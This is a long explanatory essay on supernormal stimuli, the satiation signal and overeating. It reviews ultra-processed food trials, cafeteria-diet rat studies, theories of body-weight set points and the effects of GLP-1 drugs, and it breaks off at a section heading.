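### Why selection leaves the preference in place

The overlap model gives a reason why preferences extend beyond the range in which they formed, but not why evolution left them uncorrected. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that selection cannot correct a preference for values that never occur. A gull that would abandon its own egg for one twice the size leaves as many offspring as a gull without that preference, if no such egg ever appears near its nest.

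Selection may act differently at the small end of the range. If pebbles turn up near nests, a gull that sits on them wastes its effort, so selection favours ignoring objects that are too small. In the overlap model, the pebbles are s− and the natural egg is s+. Selection then produces a response that increases from small objects to normal eggs, and overlap extends that increase to larger sizes that selection never acted on. Learned reward models in AI, which score a system's outputs, have a similar weakness on outputs unlike any in their training.

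Staddon's argument explains why a preference can persist but not why it exists. Without selection, the response to giant eggs could drift either way, so something else, such as overlap, must set the direction. The argument can be tested, because it implies that the preference should weaken where exaggerated stimuli are common and responding to them reduces fitness.

### When other species exploit the preference

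Brood parasites nearly provide that test. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick gets rid of the host's own eggs and young. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which one cuckoo chick's begging stimulated Eurasian reed warblers as much as a whole brood of their own. These hosts actually encounter an exaggerated stimulus, and they lose a brood by responding to it.

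Øistein Holen and colleagues used game theory in 2001 to work out when such manipulation can last. In their model, hosts do best to accept exaggerated signals as long as parasites are rare enough and the exaggeration stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, which depends on how common parasitism is, hosts that treat a very strong signal as the mark of a parasite can spread. Exposure to exaggerated signals therefore removes a preference only if the harm is frequent enough to justify changing a response that usually serves the host well.

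Tian and colleagues tested how barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely parasitise, respond to cuckoo begging calls. In their study area in north-eastern China, cuckoos had parasitised 62 of 373 Oriental reed warbler nests, while an earlier survey found no cases in 349 swallow nests. The researchers played recorded begging beside swallow nests and counted the parents' feeding visits. Male swallows fed their young less often during cuckoo calls than during swallow calls or silence, although the researchers had expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding. Females also fed less often, but only when the recorded cuckoos had been raised by warblers.

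The cuckoo recordings were 3.5 to 6.3 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which might explain why they were less effective, but not why feeding was lower than in silence. The silent hour always came first, so part of that drop could reflect the order of the tests, although the analysis allowed for order.

A cuckoo's call also differs from a swallow's in pattern as well as amount. It may overlap too little with the calls that swallows respond to, so exaggerating it would not help. An evolved defence seems less likely because swallows are so rarely parasitised, but they do reject foreign eggs, so the experiment cannot rule one out. In other cases, exaggerated begging does work on unfamiliar species. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which calls of the shiny cowbird, another brood parasite, increased feeding by house wrens, which it parasitises, and by great tits, which it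 does not.

Signallers can exploit a response without harming the animal that responds. Gamberale-Stille, Kazemi and colleagues (2018), in *Biased generalization of salient traits drives the evolution of warning signals*, used domestic chickens as predators that had to learn which prey were unprofitable. The more conspicuous the difference between good and bad prey, the more strongly the birds' avoidance was biased towards exaggerated versions of the bad prey's appearance. Unprofitable prey benefit from looking more extreme, and a predator that avoids them loses nothing, so there is little selection against the bias. *Endless forms of sexual selection* describes a similar process in mating, in which peak shift or an open-ended gradient could favour ever longer tails in birds. In both cases signallers extend the natural range of stimuli, so a stimulus that never occurs at one point in evolution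 may become common later, and selection can then begin to act on the response to it.

### Does the stop signal grow as well?

The responses described so far mostly make an animal approach, feed or choose something. Stopping is also a response, and stomach stretch is more like loudness than colour because a fuller stomach produces more stimulation. The overlap model may therefore apply to how stomach stretch stops feeding, but this is an inference, since Ghirlanda and Enquist did not use their model to explain satiation.

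The lamp example can also describe satiation if the first receptor measures stomach stretch and the response is to stop eating. The animal usually keeps eating at a stretch of 0.2 and usually stops at 0.5, while 0.9 is fuller than it has ever been. The index for stopping is again 0.06, 0.15 and 0.27, so the tendency to stop should be strongest at 0.9. Some evidence suggests that avoidance responses extend in this way. In 1996 Gabriella Gamberale and Birgitta Tullberg reported that domestic chicks disproportionately avoided larvae larger than the one that had given them a bad experience. However, that experiment tested responses to food the chicks could see, not to how full they were.

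If fullness does work like this, abundance alone does not make satiation fail, because more food produces a stronger signal to stop, even outside the range in which the response formed. Satiation then fails only if incentive pull remains stronger than the signal, either because pull rises during eating or because the signal stops rising while pull is still high.

The overlap model shows the second possibility, because no receptor's activation can go above 1. Suppose that in the stopping rule each unit eaten adds 2 to the satiation signal, up to a maximum of 12. With no acquisition cost, an animal eating a food with a pull of 10 still stops at 5 units. If the pull is 16, the signal never reaches it and the animal keeps eating. Without the maximum, it would have stopped at 8 units. When the signal has a maximum, a fixed increase in pull can therefore remove the limit on eating instead of only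 raising it.

The index cannot establish which of these outcomes occurs in a real animal, because it ranks one tendency to stop against another but does not put stopping and pull on a common scale. That would require measuring how hard animals will work for more food when they are fuller than at the usual end of a meal.

The signal can also weaken without reaching its ceiling. In the balloon experiments, people felt satisfied only when stomach stretch and nutrients arrived together. A small volume of rich food supplies plenty of nutrients with little stretch, so it changes the mixture of signals as well as their total. If the brain responds to that mixture as it does to colour or pitch, an unfamiliar combination could produce a weaker urge to stop than an ordinary meal with the same energy.

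## Do people and animals overeat when rich food is unlimited?

Laboratory rats usually eat chow, plain pellets that contain every nutrient they need. In 1976 Anthony Sclafani and Deleri Springer gave adult rats assorted supermarket foods along with their chow, and these rats gained far more weight than rats that had only chow. Other laboratories developed their own versions of this "cafeteria diet". Rothwell, Stock and colleagues offered four human foods a day from a list of more than 40, according to *Preclinical models for obesity research*. Over 15 days, rats of all four strains tested took in more energy and gained body fat.

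*Altered Feeding Patterns in Rats Exposed to a Palatable Cafeteria Diet* describes a 16-week experiment in which rats given cafeteria foods took in twice as much energy as rats on chow. Chow made up only 5% of what the cafeteria rats ate. Their body weight rose by about 270%, compared with 170% in the chow group, though much of both increases was normal growth. If the groups started at the same weight, the cafeteria rats ended up about 37% heavier. They kept eating a lot of fat as they gained weight. The paper suggests, based on earlier studies, that fatty food dulls the detection of fat in the mouth and intestine. If so, the diet weakens the satiation signal.

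The overeating depends on which food is available. In *Rats Eat a Cafeteria-Style Diet to Excess but Eat Smaller Amounts*, 24 rats lived on a cafeteria diet and 24 on chow. When the researchers tested the cafeteria rats with chow alone, they ate smaller amounts and ate less often, so they had not become insatiable in general. Their extra energy reserves may have been suppressing their appetite, or chow may have become less attractive after weeks of cake and meat pies. A test with chow alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

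Cafeteria experiments make it hard to tell why rats overeat, because the foods differ from chow in fat, sugar, taste and texture all at once. Each rat also picks its own mixture, which makes intake hard to calculate. Trials in people have controlled the food more closely.

### The first inpatient trial

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, compared two diets in ten men and ten women who lived on a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. Their average age was 31 and their average body mass index (BMI) was 27, which is slightly overweight. Each person ate unprocessed food for two weeks and ultra-processed food for two weeks, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. The ultra-processed menu included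 sugary cereals, canned ravioli and crisps.

The ward gave each person three meals a day and constant access to snacks, which together supplied twice the energy they needed to keep a stable weight. Participants could eat as much or as little as they liked. The researchers matched the meals, as served, for calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt, fibre and energy density (calories per gram), but the ultra-processed meals had slightly less protein.

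People ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet, an increase of about a fifth. The extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake was almost identical on the two diets. People gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Some of this change was probably water, since they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

Intake was still limited, but at a higher level. On the ultra-processed diet, participants ate roughly 3,000 kcal a day and left more than 40% of the food. Their intake on that diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, although the gap between the diets was still 459 kcal a day in the second week. Two weeks is too short to tell where intake would have settled.

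The gap also depended on the menu or the setting. Once a week, each participant spent a day in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, where they ate meals that the ward did not serve on other days. On those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 and 2,627 kcal.

The diets matched in energy density only when the drinks were counted. The ultra-processed foods contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks. These lowered the calories per gram of the whole meal, but drinks do little to make people feel full. Without them, the ultra-processed meals had 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed ones (1.96 kcal versus 1.06).

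### Is the processing itself to blame?

Most of this research uses Nova, a system that sorts foods into four groups by the extent and purpose of their processing. The groups do not depend on energy density or nutrients, as *Nova fails to appreciate the value of plant‐based meat and dairy alternatives* points out, so two ultra-processed diets can differ greatly in both. Classifying foods also takes judgement, and *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* notes that Hall's paper did not explain who classified the foods or how anyone checked the result.

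Hall's next trial varied energy density separately from processing. It also varied the share of hyper-palatable foods, which combine high levels of fat and salt, fat and sugar, or carbohydrate and salt. Participants spent a week on each of four diets with similar amounts of protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results from 18 people. The table gives the composition of the meals and approximate daily intake relative to the minimally processed diet.

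| Diet | Hyper-palatable share of energy | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) | Extra intake (kcal/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 55% | 1.01 | 170 (not significant) |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense | 56% | 1.90 | 800 |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense and hyper-palatable | 74% | 1.95 | 1,000 |

Raising energy density accounted for about 630 of the 1,000 extra calories. Adding hyper-palatable foods accounted for about 200 more, though that increase was also not statistically significant. When both matched the levels in the minimally processed diet, ultra-processed food caused little or no overeating.

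These figures are provisional. BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, lists 66 participants and a completion date of August 2025. Two months later, Hall said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here's what he eats in a day* (2025) that he was still writing up the results.

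The UPDATE trial tested people for longer and in their own homes. The trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), recruited 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and usually got at least half their energy from ultra-processed food. Each was to spend eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, eating as much as they wanted. Unlike the hospital menus, both diets followed the UK government's guidelines for healthy eating.

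People lost weight on both diets: 2.06% of body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. By their own reports, they ate 327 kcal a day less on the minimally processed diet. The minimally processed diet also did better in the first hospital trial, but here unlimited ultra-processed food did not make participants gain weight. The ultra-processed foods they were given were apparently a healthier selection than what they had been eating before.

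The comparison has other weaknesses besides self-reported intake. The effect depended on which diet came first, and 12 people withdrew, all during the minimally processed diet or the break after it. Participants rated that diet lower for flavour, so they may have eaten less partly because they enjoyed it less. Hall, a co-author of the trial, told the consumer group CSPI that the diet was also lower in calorie density. The trial therefore supports advice to eat less processed food but doesn't establish that processing caused the effect.

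*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025; in print February 2026) matched its diets more tightly, on 22 characteristics including energy density, according to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*. The researchers gave 27 people aged 18 to 25 just enough food to keep their weight stable for two weeks, then offered them an unlimited buffet breakfast. The ultra-processed diet did not raise intake at the buffet overall. Participants aged 18 to 21 did eat more after it, but they were a subgroup of a very small sample. The study also measured how the diet affected later eating, and a food could make people overeat while they are eating it without changing how much they eat afterward.

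Researchers in Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK reanalysed the existing trials in 2026 and judged any evidence that processing itself causes weight gain to be weak at best (reported in Ball, 2026, *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?*). The ultra-processed foods in the trials were usually softer and more energy-dense, and people eat more when food is soft, whether or not it is ultra-processed. Participants may also have lost weight on unprocessed diets because the food was unfamiliar, although familiarity ratings did not differ significantly between the diets in the 2019 trial.

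Processing may affect the body in ways that these trials did not isolate. SciTechDaily's *Same Calories, Same Nutrients* describes an experiment that compared two 300-calorie meals matched within 1% for fat, protein and carbohydrate. The ultra-processed meal led to a much larger release of insulin, but the experiment did not test whether people then overate.

### Where the extra calories come from

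On the ward, the food was free and ready to eat, so acquisition cost (*c* in the stopping rule) was close to zero for both diets and cannot explain the difference in intake. Outside the hospital, cost probably widens that difference, since Hall and colleagues priced a week's ingredients, at 2,000 kcal a day, at $106 for the ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones.

The ultra-processed meals may have had a stronger incentive pull (*a*), but this explanation has less support than the popular idea of irresistible junk food suggests. Participants in the 2019 study and its follow-up did not rate these meals as significantly more pleasant. But pleasantness after one bite is an incomplete measure of pull, and the hyper-palatable foods may have contributed some of the extra intake. Explanations based on the satiation signal (*b*) have more support.

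**Speed.** People ate the ultra-processed meals faster in 2019, by 17 kcal a minute, and the gut hormones that promote fullness take several minutes or more to respond. If the signal lags *L* minutes behind eating, and a person eats *r* units a minute, the stopping point becomes

n = (a − c)/b + rL

because the person eats another *rL* units before the signal catches up. The signal is as strong as before, but it acts late. With a lag of ten minutes, an extra 17 kcal a minute would add 170 kcal to a meal, or 510 over three meals. The ten minutes is only an assumption, so the close match with the trial is no evidence for it, but speed could plausibly have a large effect.

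In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that slow eating and one with textures that allow faster eating. They matched the diets for palatability, variety and energy density. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slower-eating diet, and the gap did not shrink over the two weeks. Body weight did not differ between the diets, although participants lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slower-eating one.

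Energy-dense food stretches the stomach less per calorie. If the satiation signal depended only on the weight of food, *b* per calorie would fall in inverse proportion to energy density, and people would eat 85% more calories when their food was 85% denser. In the 2019 study they ate only about a fifth more, so they must have adjusted by eating less food by weight.

A reanalysis of that trial by Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues found that the unprocessed meals were 57% larger by weight, according to HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026). People therefore ate about 36% less food by weight on the ultra-processed diet, but they would have had to eat 46% less to keep calories equal. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, which also reanalysed Hall's meals, likewise concludes that people are sensitive to calories in energy-rich meals.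 Nutrient signals evidently compensate for most, but not all, of the missing bulk.

Part of this difference arose because people on the unprocessed diet preferred foods low in energy density, mostly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues think people were balancing calories against vitamins and minerals, so a full stomach may not be the whole reason they stopped eating sooner.

Eating speed and energy density can each raise intake on its own. Intake rose with eating speed when Forde and colleagues held density constant. In the interim results of Hall's follow-up, higher density raised intake although eating speed did not differ significantly between the diets. Most ultra-processed diets combine fast eating with high density, which may help explain why the effect in Hall's original trial was so large.

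Variety may increase intake because sensory-specific satiety resets part of the satiation signal with each new food. Single-meal experiments support this, but none of the inpatient trials varied only the number of foods. Forde and colleagues matched variety, so it cannot explain the difference they found.

*Cafeteria diet impairs expression of sensory-specific satiety and stimulus-outcome learning* reports that rats on a varied, fatty "cafeteria" diet became worse at switching away from a food they had just eaten. If the same happens in people, eating this way for a long time would also weaken the satiety that limits how much they eat of each food. But variety isn't necessary for obesity in rats, since researchers produce it more often with a single high-fat food than with a cafeteria diet.

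**Protein.** Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer, biologists at the University of Sydney, propose that people regulate protein more strongly than total energy. If a diet contains less protein per calorie, people eat more of everything to reach the same amount. Raubenheimer and Simpson (2023), in *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system*, argue that this "protein leverage" has raised energy intake as fat and carbohydrate have diluted the protein in modern food. In terms of the stopping rule, *b* depends on the protein in each unit. With perfect leverage,

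energy eaten = protein target ÷ share of energy from protein

so halving the share of protein would double intake.

In the 2019 trial, people ate the same amount of protein on both diets, as protein leverage predicts. Protein supplied 14% of the energy in the ultra-processed menus and 15.6% in the other menus, so perfect leverage would raise energy intake on the ultra-processed diet by about 11% (15.6/14 ≈ 1.11). Hall and colleagues calculated that leverage could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

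Protein leverage explains the follow-up less well. Protein supplied between 18% and 20% of the energy in the four menus, so even perfect leverage could account for only about a tenth more food, whereas people ate 1,000 kcal a day more on the richest diet. Leverage might have contributed in the trial by Forde and colleagues, because the slow diet had a larger share of protein (21% against 16%), but they found that macronutrient intake did not explain the difference.

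Adding protein has also had a weaker effect than the equation predicts. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* reports that 21 young adults spent 54 hours on each of two ultra-processed diets, with 13% and 30% of energy from protein. Perfect leverage would have cut their intake by more than half on the high-protein diet, but it fell by 196 kcal a day, and they still took in 18% more energy than they used. This is compatible with a version of the hypothesis in which too little protein drives eating but too much does not stop it.

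Another difficulty is explaining why anyone short of protein would eat more of everything when they could pick foods rich in protein. Rats on a low-protein diet do pick protein-rich food, according to *Restriction of dietary protein leads to conditioned protein preference*. However, their restriction was probably more severe than most people experience, and they had only two simple foods to choose from. A person may not be able to pick out the protein in a ready meal that mixes it with fat and starch.

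Of the four explanations, energy density and speed have the best experimental support. Protein probably contributes on some diets, and the trials barely tested the role of variety. In all four explanations, the satiation signal is late, too weak per calorie, or tied to something other than calories, but it still rises as people eat, and they still stop.

### The dispute over food addiction

Some researchers think this account understates the problem for people who cannot control their eating. Unwin, Wiss and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Ultra-processed food addiction*, describe a proposed disorder with the symptoms of drug addiction: craving, tolerance, withdrawal, loss of control and continued use despite harm. Neither the World Health Organization nor the American Psychiatric Association recognises it.

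*A Critical Examination of the Practical Implications* distinguishes the main positions on food addiction. Some researchers hold that certain foods, usually processed ones high in fat or carbohydrate, are addictive in the way drugs are. Others accept that people can become addicted to the behaviour of eating, but point out that nobody has found an ingredient in food that plays the role of nicotine in tobacco. Sceptics reject both ideas or consider them unnecessary.

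Robert Lustig, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, defends the idea that food can be addictive. In *The battle over "food addiction"*, Lustig (2025) calls the usual objections "rationalizations", including that people need food to survive and that not everyone exposed becomes addicted. He has a point about these two, since nobody needs soft drinks to survive and most people who drink alcohol do not become addicted to it either. *Ultra-Processed Food, Reward System and Childhood Obesity* reports supporters' further argument that brain areas involved in reward and self-control respond similarly to ultra-processed food and drugs. This is weaker evidence, since the same areas are involved in many ordinary pleasures.

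The feeding trials do not settle whether ultra-processed food is addictive. If it were strongly addictive for most people, we would expect them to want it more, and so eat more, with exposure. In the 2019 trial, intake fell over the two weeks. But Hall and colleagues had excluded volunteers with eating disorders, who may be the people most likely to lose control, and two weeks may be too short for an addiction to develop. In UPDATE, people reported better control over their cravings on both diets, with a larger improvement on the minimally processed one. That is consistent with some foods provoking craving, but it does not show dependence.

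A rival explanation, which many specialists in eating disorders accept, is that dieting causes the cravings and binges. *Abstinence-based treatment of comorbid eating disorders and ultra-processed food addiction* describes evidence that people with disordered eating, and people who weigh less than they once did, pay unusual attention to cues for high-calorie food.

The two explanations lead to opposite treatments. If the food is addictive, a patient may need to give it up entirely, as many people with alcoholism give up drinking. If restriction drives the binges, banning favourite foods could make them worse, and the patient would do better to eat regularly and include those foods.

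## Where does overeating stop, and can the limit be restored?

Rich food does not seem to remove the limit on eating altogether, because most US adults have constant access to it and are not obese. The US National Center for Health Statistics measured a national sample of adults between August 2021 and August 2023 and found that 40.3% were obese (a BMI of 30 or more), including 9.4% who were severely obese (a BMI of 40 or more). Many of the other 60% were overweight. The World Health Organization estimated that 16% of adults worldwide were obese in 2022.

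Food environments differ somewhat within a country because income, neighbourhood and working hours affect what food a person can easily get. Still, these figures fit a limit that has moved by different amounts in different people much better than one that has vanished.

The limit nearly disappears in people with Prader–Willi syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. They are hungry most of the time and feel little fullness. Their families often have to lock food away, and some patients have died after eating until their stomachs ruptured.

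### Why weight levels off

LeDuc and colleagues estimate that the average adult stores about 3,000 kcal a year as added weight. That is about 8 kcal a day, the energy in one or two peanuts. A kilogram of fat tissue holds about 7,700 kcal, so the yearly gain is roughly 0.4 kg.

It would be a mistake to conclude that someone who adds two peanuts to their daily diet will gain 0.4 kg every year. A heavier body uses more energy, both at rest and in moving about, so the surplus shrinks as weight rises. In 2011 Kevin Hall and colleagues estimated that an adult needs about 24 kcal a day more for each kilogram gained. If a person permanently eats *s* kcal a day more than before, then after a gain of *w* kilograms the daily surplus is

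s − 24w

and weight stops rising at w = s/24. The table shows the result for an extra 100 kcal a day, about one slice of bread.

| Time since the change | Surplus left (kcal/day) | Weight gained | Gain if the surplus never shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 2.8 kg | 4.7 kg |
| 2 years | 10 | 3.7 kg | 9.5 kg |
| 3 years | 3 | 4.0 kg | 14.2 kg |
| 10 years | 0 | 4.2 kg | 47.4 kg |

To gain 0.4 kg every year, a person therefore has to keep eating slightly more. After ten years and 4 kg, they need an extra 96 kcal a day to maintain the added weight, plus the 8 kcal they are still storing. Their intake has risen by about 100 kcal a day, but so gradually that they would probably not notice.

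In this calculation, weight levels off without any change in satiation. The person keeps eating the larger amount, and the body's energy use rises to match it. But the calculation assumes that intake has a limit. If each meal were larger than the last, weight would never settle.

### Feeding people a fixed surplus

Claude Bouchard and colleagues at Laval University in Quebec published the best-known overfeeding experiment in 1990. They recruited 12 pairs of young male identical twins, who lived under supervision and exercised little. Each man ate 1,000 kcal more than he needed on 84 of 100 days, so all of them had the same total surplus of 84,000 kcal.

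The men gained 8.1 kg on average, but individual gains ranged from 4.3 to 13.3 kg. Twins tended to gain similar amounts. The variance in weight gain between pairs was about three times the variance within them, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers. The resemblance was stronger for fat deep in the abdomen, where the ratio was about six to one.

According to *Considerations on efforts needed to improve our understanding of the genetics*, such results indicate that genes control a substantial part of the variation in weight gain. But the twins had grown up together, and Bouchard's team did not include fraternal twins, who would have helped to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. Other evidence makes a large genetic contribution likely. *Beyond BMI* notes that identical twins have similar weights even when raised apart, and that more than 500 genes play some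 part in human obesity, though probably only 15 have major effects.

The researchers decided how much the men ate, so the experiment could not reveal inherited differences in satiation. It measured what each man's body did with the surplus, including how much it burned and how much it stored as fat or muscle. Outside the laboratory, people also differ in how large a surplus they eat. Some of the genes with major effects on body weight act on appetite. Mutations in MC4R, for example, damage a brain receptor through which POMC neurons normally reduce eating.

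Genes don't fix a person's weight either. In *Polygenic risk of obesity and BMI trajectories over 36 years*, Berntzen, Palviainen and colleagues (2023) followed 3,227 pairs of same-sex Finnish twins. They looked especially closely at pairs whose BMIs differed by 3 or more, which is at least 9 kg for people 1.75 m tall. Some of these pairs were identical twins.

The period after overfeeding is more informative about satiation, because people can again choose how much to eat. Overfed laboratory animals stop eating until their weight returns to normal, according to *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*. People seem to compensate less completely. In *Long-term increase of fat mass after a four week intervention*, participants ate about 70% more than usual for four weeks, mostly fast food, and gained 6.4 kg. A year later they had lost most of it without being told to, but they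 were still 1.5 kg heavier on average, and only a third were within half a kilogram of their starting weight. By two and a half years they had gained more weight, while a comparison group's weight had not changed.

People also differ in how much weight they gain around festivals. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes cultures in which young people deliberately fatten themselves before marriage. Some gain easily, while others have to work at it. In wealthy countries, people gain about half a kilogram on average over the winter holidays, and most of the gain occurs in those who are already overweight. Their defence against overeating may be weaker, or they may simply eat more at holidays.

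### Set points and settling points

The idea that the body defends a particular weight goes back to the early 1950s, when the physiologist Gordon Kennedy proposed that fat releases a signal that the brain compares with a target, called the set point. If fat exceeds this target, the brain reduces hunger or increases energy use until the excess is gone. The discovery of leptin in 1994 gave the theory a plausible signal.

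The rival idea is a settling point, at which weight stabilises without a target, as in the calculation for the slice of bread. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014) favour this account in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* because a defended set point is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity.

John Speakman, a biologist at the University of Aberdeen, combined the two in his dual intervention point model. In this model, the body strongly resists further weight loss below a lower boundary and resists further gain above an upper one. Between these boundaries, weight drifts with food and circumstances.

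The models differ in how much appetite falls as weight rises. Let *g* be the reduction in daily intake for each kilogram gained. The final gain is then

w = s/(24 + g)

In 2016 David Polidori, Hall and colleagues studied people taking a diabetes drug that makes the body lose sugar in urine, and estimated that their appetite rose by about 100 kcal a day for each kilogram they lost. The table applies that figure to weight gain, which is only an assumption, and places Speakman's upper boundary at an arbitrary 10 kg above the starting weight.

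| Model | When appetite falls | Gain from an extra 100 kcal/day | Gain from an extra 500 kcal/day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling point | Never | 4.2 kg | 20.8 kg |
| Set point | After any gain | 0.8 kg | 4.0 kg |
| Dual intervention point | Only past the upper boundary | 4.2 kg | 12.1 kg |

A modest increase in food gives the same result whether body weight has a settling point or two boundaries, so researchers can only tell the two models apart by studying large changes in weight.

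None of the models fits all the evidence. A pure settling point cannot explain why people become so much hungrier after losing weight. A symmetrical set point cannot explain why whole populations have become heavier, unless modern surroundings raise the set point. But a theory that allows this without specifying how could fit almost any weight. The idea of a raised set point also does poorly in some direct tests. *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control* cites leptin infusions in mice which suggest that high leptin does not define a new set point in obesity.

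A model with two boundaries fits the asymmetry LeDuc and colleagues describe, in which the body resists weight loss much more than weight gain. But nobody can measure a person's upper boundary in advance, so the model is difficult to refute. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* reports no consensus among researchers and suggests that, in affluent societies, the food environment and culture may override whatever biological control exists.

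### Thrifty genes and drifty genes

One evolutionary explanation for people's weak defence against weight gain is the "thrifty gene" hypothesis. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that "thrifty" genes, which help people store energy quickly when food is plentiful, had helped their ancestors survive famine. He was mainly trying to explain diabetes, but others extended the idea to obesity. *Fatness and fitness* distinguishes this hypothesis from the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis, in which early experience rather than inheritance prepares the body for scarcity.

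Speakman objects that if thrifty genes had been so useful for so long, everyone would now have them and nearly everyone in a rich country would be obese. If a variant starts as 1% of the population's copies of a gene, and each copy raises its carrier's reproductive success by 1%, its ratio to other versions grows by about 1% a generation. It reaches 99% after roughly 920 generations, or 23,000 years, so almost everyone would have it after two million years of regular famine.

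Defenders of Neel's hypothesis reply that severe famine became common only with farming. In 12,000 years, or about 480 generations, the same variant would reach around 55%, so many people would still lack it. They add that famine reduces fertility, so body fat can be an advantage even if few adults starve to death. Speakman answers that famines were infrequent and killed mainly small children and old people, often through disease, so extra fat probably gave much less than a 1% advantage.

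His own "drifty gene" explanation is that predators once kept the upper boundary from rising, because fat animals are easier to catch. Once human ancestors had weapons, fire and social groups, perhaps two million years ago, predators no longer removed those with a high boundary. Random mutations then raised the boundary in some families and left it low in others. The reasoning resembles Staddon's argument about oversized eggs, since selection cannot maintain a limit if exceeding it does not reduce survival or reproduction.

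This account can explain why people vary so much, but a trait influenced by hundreds of genes would also vary under many other histories. The genetic evidence is mixed. In 2016 Guanlin Wang and Speakman looked for signs of selection at common variants linked to BMI and found few, and no consistent selection for fatness. That year Ryan Minster and colleagues described a variant of the gene CREBRF that is common in Samoans and rare elsewhere, raises BMI and shows signs of past selection, so it could be a thrifty gene in that one population. The weakest part of Speakman's account is its history, because nobody can observe how predators affected the weight of early humans.

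### Is the cause intake or inactivity?

People in rich countries sit more than farmers and foragers do, so they might have become heavier because they use less energy, without eating more. In *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (2025), McGrosky, Luke, Speakman and colleagues tested this in 4,213 adults from 34 populations, from Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to city dwellers in the United States. Participants drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the researchers estimated their energy use from how quickly these left the body over one or two weeks.

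People in richer populations used more energy in total because they were larger. After adjustment for body size, total energy use was about 6% lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed. Energy use at rest was 11% lower, possibly because people there have fewer infections to fight. Energy use during activity did not differ significantly. McGrosky and colleagues calculated that differences in energy use could explain at most a tenth of the rise in BMI and body fat that comes with economic development. They attribute most of the rest to higher intake.

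That intake was inferred from energy use, not measured directly. Participants' weight was stable, so they must have absorbed about as much energy as they used, and people in richer populations used more. But a larger body needs more food to maintain its size, so higher intake is partly a result of being larger as well as a cause. In the 25 populations with suitable diet records, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet, but comparing populations at one time cannot establish that the food was responsible.

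McGrosky and colleagues mention that physical activity may help regulate hunger and satiety. If so, sitting all day could also raise weight by weakening the satiation signal. This analysis would miss inactivity's role because the effect would appear in the data as higher intake.

### Strengthening the signal with drugs

Researchers can test the mechanism with drugs that imitate GLP-1, because these strengthen a satiation signal while the food around the patient stays the same. The body breaks down its own GLP-1 within minutes, whereas semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, has a half-life of about a week. In a trial published by Friedrichsen and colleagues in 2021, people with obesity who had taken semaglutide for 20 weeks ate 35% less at an unlimited lunch than people on placebo.

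In the stopping rule, the simplest description is that the drug raises *b*, so that each mouthful has more effect. But the drug's level hardly changes during a meal, so it may instead subtract a constant *d* from the urge to eat:

n = (a − c − d)/b

With *a* = 16, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0, a meal would end at 8 units. It would end at 6 units if *d* were 4 or if *b* rose to 2.67. We cannot tell from meal size alone which change occurred, and the drug may also reduce the food's pull.

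The main trials found large effects on weight. The table gives average losses as a percentage of starting weight.

| Trial and year | Treatment | Length | Loss on treatment | Loss on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP 1 (2021) | Semaglutide | 68 weeks | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| SURMOUNT-1 (2022) | Tirzepatide, highest dose | 72 weeks | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| REDEFINE 1 (2025) | Semaglutide and cagrilintide | 68 weeks | 20.4% | 3.0% |

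Tirzepatide imitates GLP-1 and GIP, another gut hormone. Cagrilintide imitates amylin, a hormone that the pancreas releases with insulin and that also promotes fullness. In REDEFINE 1, people taking semaglutide alone lost 11.9 percentage points more of their body weight than people taking placebo, and those taking cagrilintide alone lost 8.5 points more. People taking both lost 17.4 points more than the placebo group, which is less than the sum of the separate effects (20.4 points) but more than either drug achieved alone. Several satiation signals therefore still work in people with obesity, and their effects partly add up.

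Weight also levels off on these drugs. Patients reach a lower weight at which their reduced intake matches their reduced needs.

### What happens when treatment stops

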